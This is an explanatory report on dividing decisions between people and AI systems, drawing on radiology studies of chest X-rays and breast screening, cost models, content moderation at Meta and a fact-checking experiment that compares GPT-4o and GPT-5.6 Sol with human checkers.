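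Martin found that two traits predicted how much radiologists gained from the AI. Among radiologists with similar calibration (how closely average confidence matches accuracy), those who were one standard deviation more accurate without the AI gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Combining these figures gives an expected gain of about 1.7 points for a less accurate but well-calibrated radiologist, and an expected loss of about 0.7 points for a more accurate but poorly calibrated one.

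These patterns are too uncertain a basis for deciding who should see the predictions. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and the link with calibration wasn't statistically significant in either the first or the second design alone. The analysis also doesn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make the AI more useful to them. An earlier study of 140 of the radiologists, using other measures of performance, found that unassisted performance didn't consistently predict who benefited.

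### The proposal to separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped to run the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed giving AI systems and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they suggest:

- The AI starts, for example by gathering relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
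- The radiologist starts, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides cases by complexity, with the AI handling some, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

Only the third arrangement is routing, and it is the only one the allocation exercise directly supports. The first two divide the steps of a single case, so a radiologist still examines every patient. They could save time and avoid some double counting, but the experiment didn't test them. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They also expect hospitals to mix the arrangements. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but have doctors go first when teaching junior staff.

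Others want to keep people and AI working together. The radiologist Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that patients don't want AI systems to provide their care autonomously, so the priority should be better collaboration. Patients' preference would be a reason to keep a radiologist involved even where doing so didn't improve accuracy. But Kottler accepts that an AI might take the leading role in some tasks, such as deciding which cases are urgent, so the disagreement is mainly about whether AI should ever make the final decision.

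*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, because attempts to make clinical AI autonomous have revealed fundamental limitations. This objection applies more strongly to replacing doctors altogether than to role separation, which leaves difficult cases to doctors. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that teamwork is the safer default, since radiologists became less accurate when they saw an uncertain AI's prediction.

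### X-rays that no radiologist reads

The clearest candidates for automation are X-rays that an AI confidently judges to be normal. ChestLink, a product certified for use in Europe, already produces final reports on some of these without a radiologist, according to *Improve Diagnostic Quality*, a page by its maker, Oxipit. Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows* describes its adoption by Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask whether British hospitals could do the same in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

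Whether this is safe depends on how many abnormal X-rays the AI clears by mistake. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* covers a study of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, 1,100 of which were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, far more than the radiologists' reports did. The share of X-rays it clears matters too, because a system can reach high sensitivity by flagging almost everything, which would save very little work.

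*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of published studies, found that AI systems could handle an average of 42.3% of X-rays on their own, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%. In one study of more than half a million X-rays, the share was 54.8%. It ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely because some included ordinary patients and others included groups with much more disease.

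Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them abnormal, and its AI matches the review's averages. The AI clears 423 X-rays, including about four that are abnormal. At $10 per read, this saves $4,230, or almost $1,000 for each abnormality the AI misses. If radiologists would also have missed half of those, the saving is nearly $2,000 per additional miss. That trade-off might be acceptable for an old scar but not for a treatable cancer, so a hospital needs to know which abnormalities its AI misses as well as how many.

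Random audits would take a long time to show this. If the hospital audited 5% of the cleared X-rays, it would expect to find one of the AI's misses for about every 4,500 X-rays it took.

Recent decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration concern tools that keep a radiologist involved. In September 2026, the agency cleared software that helps detect and locate abnormalities on chest X-rays. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that it is one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In June, the agency had given "breakthrough" status to a tool that drafts preliminary reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status speeds up review but isn't approval.

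AI-drafted reports would still need careful checking. In a study covered by ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI-written reports were about as likely as radiologists' reports to be acceptable by the usual criterion, but more likely to need revision. The AI caught more of the abnormalities that needed referral but also raised more false alarms. Most chest radiologists surveyed didn't consider its reports reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

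## Evidence from radiology on breast screening

Breast screening is a better test of how to divide work than chest X-rays, because researchers can eventually learn about many of the mistakes. If radiologists recall a woman for more tests, a biopsy can establish whether she has cancer. If they miss a woman's cancer, a doctor may diagnose it before her next screening, in which case it is called an interval cancer.

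Most organised programmes in Europe also use double reading. As *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains, two radiologists assess each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a further review usually follows if either sees something suspicious. An AI therefore has to be compared with two radiologists. Double reading also takes a lot of work per cancer found, because cancers are rare. In the Swedish trial described below, radiologists made about 420 readings for every cancer they found.

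Not every interval cancer results from a misread mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases.

### Four ways to divide the reading

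AI can take part in screening in several ways, which guard against different errors.

| Arrangement | Errors it guards against | Errors it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second radiologist | Misses by the remaining radiologist or the AI | Cancers that both miss |
| AI clears low-risk scans and nobody reads them | Radiologists' false alarms on those scans | The AI's misses |
| AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan | The AI's misses, and one radiologist's misses on high-risk scans | A single radiologist's misses on lower-risk scans |
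| AI flags suspicious scans that a radiologist called normal | Radiologists' misses | Cancers the AI also misses |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI is a form of combination, and using AI to clear low-risk scans is routing. Replacing one of two readers saves less than half the work, because people must still settle disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this replacement on 275,900 past cases. The share of cases needing further review rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, and the human workload fell by 30% to 45%.

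### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, which were 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but were told to read the scan themselves before revealing the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

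| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from rates) | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%, and needed 44% fewer readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

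MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had. Having fewer people read each scan wouldn't by itself find more cancers, so the extra detection probably came from the AI's scores and marks. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. One possible reason for the difference is that radiologists in MASAI read each scan before they saw the marks. They also didn't simply follow the AI. They recalled only 39% of the women with the very highest scores, although they were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

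The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with 16 radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes may get different results.

### From decision referral to PRAIM

A German study tested another division of work, first on past scans and then in clinics. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) call it decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI classifies the scans it is confident about as normal or suspicious, and a radiologist classifies the rest without seeing the AI's assessment. The table gives results from two screening sites whose scans the researchers hadn't used to develop the AI.

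| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

These results show complementarity on both measures. The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the scans it was confident about, and it correctly cleared 63% of all scans. However, the comparison was with one radiologist rather than two. The data also included only cancers that double reading had found, so they could not show whether the AI would find cancers that double reading missed.

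In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues published another test on past scans, this time of CoDoC, which learns when to rely on a clinician. A later Dutch study also supports the general approach. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that dividing more than 41,000 past mammograms between AI and radiologists would have cut workload by 38%, with similar rates of detection and recall.

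In the PRAIM study, 12 German screening sites used a cautious version of decision referral. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal, the AI showed an alert prompting them to reconsider. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI to the 201,079 for whom neither did.

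After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same. The alerts seem to account for most of the increase. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

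PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for scans tagged as normal, then switched to other software for harder scans. Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan, and several checks supported their result. But adjustment can't give the same assurance as random assignment.

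In the study, radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal. Leaving all these scans unread would have saved about 310,000 readings but missed those 20 cancers, or one for every 15,500 readings saved.

The true number of readings saved per missed cancer may be lower. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI rated as normal, almost twice the rate in the AI group. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers among such scans, or one for every 8,600 readings saved. Chance could explain the difference, as could the way radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. Effort crowd-out would also produce it, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert.

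### Finding more cancers and saving time

Finding more cancers and saving radiologists' time are separate benefits that can come from different uses of the same AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It reports on GEMINI, a Scottish study that ran an AI alongside double reading for 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 scans that radiologists hadn't recalled. Radiologists looked at these again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that ordinary screening had found.

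The researchers also simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist that a scan was normal. The table compares both uses with double reading.

| Use of AI | Cancers found | Recall rate | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging scans after double reading | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Second reader for scans that look normal | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
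| Both | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The AI's flags found the extra cancers but added work and recalls. Using the AI as the second reader saved enough of both to offset the increase. The simulation assumes that the first radiologist would read just as carefully without a human colleague as backup. The AI couldn't assess about 10% of scans, which would still need ordinary double reading.

Counting readings can exaggerate the time saved, because the scans that AI removes tend to be quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on others. At those speeds, the 57% of scans that the AI tagged as normal would take up only about 43% of the reading time.

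In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, which went further than PRAIM, no radiologist read the scans that the AI rated as low-risk. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a 63.6% reduction in workload. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so false alarms must also have risen by roughly 15%. By contrast, De Vries and colleagues cite a 20.5% fall in recalls in Denmark's Capital Region, where AI is already in routine use, along with a 33.5% reduction in reading workload and one more cancer found per 1,000 women.

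An AI that works well on past scans may still need adjusting at each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Using it as the second reader would have cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But when researchers ran it in the background at 12 sites, they had to reset its thresholds because the new scans differed from the old ones.

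AI can also help to decide who needs another test, which matters because some cancers don't show up on mammograms, however well they are read. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial among women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

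### What each arrangement costs

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) models the cost of screening to a healthcare organisation in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. It compares radiologists reading every scan, AI reading every scan, and delegation, in which AI clears low-risk scans and radiologists read the rest. The model's main inputs are listed below.

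| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 0.127% |
| Radiologist's reading | $167 |
| AI's reading | $6 to $43 |
| Follow-up tests after a recall | $1,224 to $2,612 |
| Legal cost of a missed cancer | $756,156 to $1,157,866 |
| Cancers a radiologist catches | 85.6% |
| Healthy women a radiologist recalls | 9.5% |

The expected cost per woman when radiologists read everything is

cost = reading + (chance of recall × follow-up) + (chance of a missed cancer × legal cost)

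With the middle figure for follow-up and the lower legal cost, the total is about $167 + $184 + $138 = $489. Reading the scan accounts for only about a third of it.

Ahsen and colleagues then tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms, using 18 algorithms from a competition. When they assumed low AI and legal costs, delegation with the best algorithm cost $344 per woman, 31% less than the $498 for radiologists alone. When they assumed high AI and legal costs, it cost $457, 17.5% less than the $553 for radiologists alone. Under the high-cost assumption, delegation was the cheapest strategy for only the top four algorithms.

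Delegation in this model can't lead to finding any cancer that the radiologist would miss, because the AI never prompts a second look at a scan that the radiologist calls normal. All the savings therefore come from fewer readings and fewer false alarms. Adding alerts like those in PRAIM might also reduce the cost of missed cancers.

The best strategy depends on how common the disease is. At the actual rate of breast cancer, the best choice changes from radiologists alone to delegation and then to full automation as the AI improves. If only 0.02% of women had cancer, having a radiologist read every scan would avoid about $129 per woman in legal costs but add about $182 in unnecessary follow-up. It would then be better for radiologists to read only the riskiest scans, or none if the AI is good enough.

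Automation can also be the cheapest option when a disease is common. If 3% of women had cancer, the cancers that radiologists missed would cost about $3,270 per woman, while following up every woman would cost about $1,920. An AI set to recall almost everyone would therefore cost less than a radiologist who missed one cancer in seven.

Legal rules also matter, especially if courts treat an AI's mistakes more harshly than a doctor's. Suppose an AI clears 6,000 scans, including one with a cancer that a radiologist would have found. Not having a radiologist read those scans saves about $1 million in fees, but the missed cancer adds $756,156 in legal costs. If the law doubled the cost of an AI's misses, that would rise to $1.5 million, and clearing the scans would lose money unless it also avoided enough false alarms. Ahsen and colleagues suggest that governments could use stricter liability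 to slow automation while regulation catches up. Raising the legal cost of all misses, not just the AI's, makes delegation the best choice in fewer situations, and both full automation and radiologists alone the best choice in more.

The legal figures are the model's weakest part. They are based on average payouts, as though every missed cancer led to a successful claim. If only one in ten did, the lower legal cost would fall to about $76,000, and clearing every woman without looking at her scan would cost about $96 per woman, less than a radiologist's fee. The best option under the model would then be not to screen at all, because the model counts harm to patients only when the organisation has to pay for it. It is therefore a better guide to a hospital's financial incentives than to how a country should run its screening.

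*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* includes patients' health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. Letting AI alone read the low-risk scans saved the most money on screening, but reduced the health gain over ordinary double reading from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2.

### Whether the extra cancers would have caused harm

Finding more cancers helps only if earlier treatment prevents harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which haven't yet invaded the surrounding tissue. In PRAIM, one extra cancer was found per 1,000 women. About 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. MASAI's results are more reassuring, since 53 of the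 76 extra cancers were invasive and low-grade in situ cancers did not increase.

MASAI's interval cancer results don't settle the question, though. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in it overall. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in the two groups. Some of the 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, some may be overdiagnosed, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

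This also makes the trial's sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, harder to interpret. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. Without the 65 cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%.

Results from later screening rounds and larger trials would help separate these explanations. England launched a larger trial called EDITH in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. At MASAI's rates, that many women would have over 1,000 interval cancers, compared with about 175 in MASAI, so researchers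 could detect a much smaller difference.

### Whether AI alone would have matched the team

MASAI and PRAIM compared people using AI with people working without it, and they pass the weaker test described at the start. They can't establish complementarity because neither included a group in which AI alone read the women's scans.

Other evidence on AI alone is mixed. In the decision-referral study, it was less accurate than one radiologist. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found, using Australian data, that AI compared well with individual radiologists but did not match a system with several readers. AuntMinnie reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists met to review the scans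 that the AI flagged, so people still helped to rule out its false alarms.

AI's false alarms could be expensive. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, a modelling study, AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for double reading. But it also produced 4,097 false alarms and raised total costs.

A better AI might change these results, but it wouldn't necessarily correct more of the radiologists' errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the AI used in MASAI on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

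## Evidence from content moderation and fact-checking

Most content moderation decisions can't be checked the way a biopsy can check a radiologist's reading of a mammogram, because whether a post breaks the rules depends partly on how someone interprets them. Even so, Meta has reportedly given AI about half of the reviews that people used to do. Fact-checking is a similar task with clearer answers, so an experiment on it gives more precise evidence about how to divide the work between people and AI.

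### How platforms decide about posts

Moderation usually starts with software that scans posts and removes those it rates as clear violations. Doubtful posts, and many that users report, go into a queue for human reviewers. Users can then appeal removals. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has used AI to detect spam and abuse for years, while moderators from contractors such as Accenture reviewed posts by hand.

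Automatic removal and the review queue are forms of routing. An appeal adds a second judgment, but only when a user asks for one. People whose harmful posts stay up have no reason to appeal, so appeals mostly correct wrongful removals.

Appeals are also a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Only 40 of the wronged users appeal, so the other 60 wrongly removed posts stay down. Another 60 users appeal even though their posts did break the rules. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they restore 40% of the appealed posts, although only 10% of the removals were mistakes.

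The main reason to automate moderation is volume, because a backlog can delay reviews until most of the harm is done. AI and people also tend to make different mistakes. Older moderation tools struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, think newer systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Dialect can also mislead an AI, as in the earlier test on tweets.

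People are more likely to miss patterns spread across several signals. In an example from Meta (2026), someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed its password and edited its profile. A reviewer might find each step harmless, but the AI recognised the combination as a hijacking. People also get tired, as radiologists did when reading mammograms in the late morning, and moderators may have to look at disturbing images all day.

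An AI doesn't tire, but a single fault can affect every post it handles, whereas thousands of human reviewers are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Measuring error overlap requires a right answer for each item, and in moderation even the official answer can change. Meta decided to leave a deepfake of a local politician on Facebook. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the company should have removed it because it contained hate speech against refugees. Whether a reviewer who kept the video made an error therefore depends on which decision is used as the right answer.

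Reviewers' labels can also change even if the posts stay the same. Meta's estimate of how common adult nudity and sexual activity are on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. An AI tested against the old labels could therefore have seemed too strict for flagging posts that reviewers would have flagged under the new procedures.

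Unclear rules make it harder to tell whether people or AI are more accurate. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board has "due process concerns" about how Meta handles account bans. If trained reviewers agree with each other on only 85% of one type of post, an AI that agrees with one of them on 85% may be no less accurate than they are. Changing how posts are divided between people and AI can't settle such cases, because the organisation first has to decide what its rule means.

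### An experiment on fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) avoided most of this ambiguity by using factual statements based on Wikipedia. Their database contained 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. For each statement, they took the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, then calibrated them against the known answers.

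The human fact-checkers were American adults recruited online. They could use outside sources, including a Google search that was linked for them, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They learned the right answer after each statement.

An organisation could choose which range of statements to automate, and whether to show people an exact probability, a vague signal or nothing for the rest. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers measured one curve and used it to predict how well any combination would work.

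The curve is V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of its being true at x. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. A calibrated AI is therefore right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always seeing the AI's probability. The table gives four points from the resulting curve.

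| AI's probability of "true" | AI alone | Person who sees it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People were more accurate than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying it. To predict the accuracy of dividing the work this way, the researchers took the higher of the two accuracies at each probability and averaged them, weighted by how often the AI produced each probability.

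The curve's shape also determines whether to show people the AI's exact probabilities. V(x) is convex, lowest in the middle and bending upwards on both sides. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of statements a 24% probability and the other half 81%. People who see the exact figures will get about 76% right, the average of 73% and 79%. If they learn only that the average probability is 52.5%, they will get about 63% right. With a convex curve, an exact probability is always at least as useful as a vaguer one. But if a confident AI made people much less careful, the curve could dip near its ends, and it could then be better to hide some of that confidence.

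This method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. People shown "70%" would have to be equally accurate whether the AI gave every statement in the batch 70%, or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. That is unlikely if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. The overlap in evidence seems to have been small here, since the correlations between human and AI assessments were 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

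### What the mixed arrangements achieved

In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who each judged eight statements per arrangement. In the table, human time is an average over all statements, including those nobody read.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
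| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Assistance improved people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but they were still a point less accurate than the AI alone. The two arrangements that divided the statements between people and the AI were 1.4 and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so both achieved complementarity. They also took less than half as much human time as having people judge every statement with assistance.

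Showing people the AI's probability for each statement they received made almost no difference. The AI was unsure about all of those statements, so its probabilities gave people little information. The 0.2-point difference between the two divisions could easily be due to chance.

At the $40 an hour used earlier, dividing 1,000 statements between the AI and unaided people would cost about $180 in human time and avoid 14 of the AI's errors, or about $13 per error avoided. Having people decide all 1,000 with the AI's help would cost about $500 and add ten errors.

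The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people working alone, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for people too. A router trained only on people's unaided answers would have made larger errors. It would have predicted that people would get 61% right on the statements that the AI rated as probably false, but with the AI's signal they got 73% right. Raghu and colleagues, and Mozannar and Sontag, trained their routers on unaided human answers. Such answers are suitable for deciding who should work alone, but not for predicting how well people will do once they see the AI's answer.

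### Why assisted people fell short

Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

In the log-odds model described earlier, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, when both should have been about 1. Suppose someone's search turns up evidence that would justify 75% confidence that a statement is true, while the AI gives it a 20% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 43%, so the answer should be "false". With the participants' weights, the result is 66% and the answer is "true". Correcting only the weight on the AI's evidence still gives 59%. Correcting only the weight on the person's own evidence gives just under 50%, which changes the answer to "false".

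The same pattern held across the whole experiment. Correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, telling amateurs to trust the AI more would help less than showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

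Effort crowd-out was a smaller problem. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But this had little effect on the quality of their own judgments, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

The researchers also calculated how accurate a good formula would be if it combined the AI's probability with the assisted person's assessment of every statement. It would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best division of the work. People made these assessments after seeing the AI's probability, and independent assessments might have improved accuracy more.

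### What changes with a stronger model

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could keep the curve and replace the AI. Their August 2026 version uses GPT-5.6 Sol and 5,000 of the statements. The last three columns are predictions.

| Model | AI alone | People see its probability for every statement | Best division | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
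| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Replacing GPT-4o as used in the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol with web search reduces the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 points to 0.4 before rounding. People still have an expected advantage on the statements sent to them, but it is usually tiny because most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people do better.

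With GPT-4o, giving people AI assistance on every statement was predicted to be slightly more accurate than using the AI alone, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it would be 3.4 points less accurate. People who overrule the AI as often as before reduce accuracy more when the AI is usually right.

The remaining human work might still be worth paying for. If a person takes about 44 seconds per statement, as in the experiment, checking the 139 statements out of every 1,000 that GPT-5.6 Sol leaves to people would cost about $68 and avoid four errors, or $17 per error avoided. For GPT-4o, the cost is about $10 per error avoided. An organisation could get below either average by sending people only the most uncertain statements.

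Even the gain of 0.4 points may be too high. The measured gain with GPT-4o was 1.6 points, lower than the 2.3 predicted on these 5,000 statements. The original participants could also search the web when the AI couldn't, so they had information it lacked. When GPT-5.6 Sol searches too, that advantage mostly disappears, and the statements it remains unsure about may be ones a search can't settle. The old curve would then overstate how well people do on those statements.

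The method of measuring a model's confidence also matters. GPT-4o was nearly 6 points less accurate when the researchers asked it to state a probability than when they used its next-word probabilities. They had to use stated probabilities for GPT-5.6 Sol, and these often seemed to be rounded, so they may not reflect all the information the model has.

Faulty labels also affect the comparison. When the researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If that proportion holds generally, the model was clearly wrong on about 5% of statements, down from an apparent 13.6%. The same labels understate people's accuracy, so it isn't clear how correcting them would change the best division of work.

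This experiment used politically neutral statements and amateur participants. Professional fact-checkers might add more, particularly on new claims that no reliable source has yet covered. People may also want one answer to be true when a claim is political, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave for future research.

### Letting moderators write the router's rules

Routing posts by the AI's confidence can fail when they differ from its training data, because an AI can be confidently wrong about slang it has never seen. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, propose that people write rules for when to trust the AI. For example, moderators might let it decide alone on comments that contain a familiar insult, but not on those about a breaking news story.

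Writing rules saves moderators time because one rule can settle thousands of later decisions. Assisting them on each comment would be too slow for so many fairly low-stakes decisions. Lai and colleagues tested the use of such rules in a randomised experiment with two datasets, one similar to the AI's training data and one different from it. They conclude that the rules show promise for improving the AI's performance.

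Rules of this kind suit moderation because many of the AI's mistakes have recognisable causes, such as satire or a particular language. The rules also need updating, since a safe rule may fail once users invent a new code word. Random audits of the posts that each rule leaves to the AI would show when a rule has failed.

### Meta's move to AI review

In May 2025, Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its moderation rules, according to WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would depend less on contractors. AI would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including those about appeals over disabled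 accounts and reports to law enforcement.

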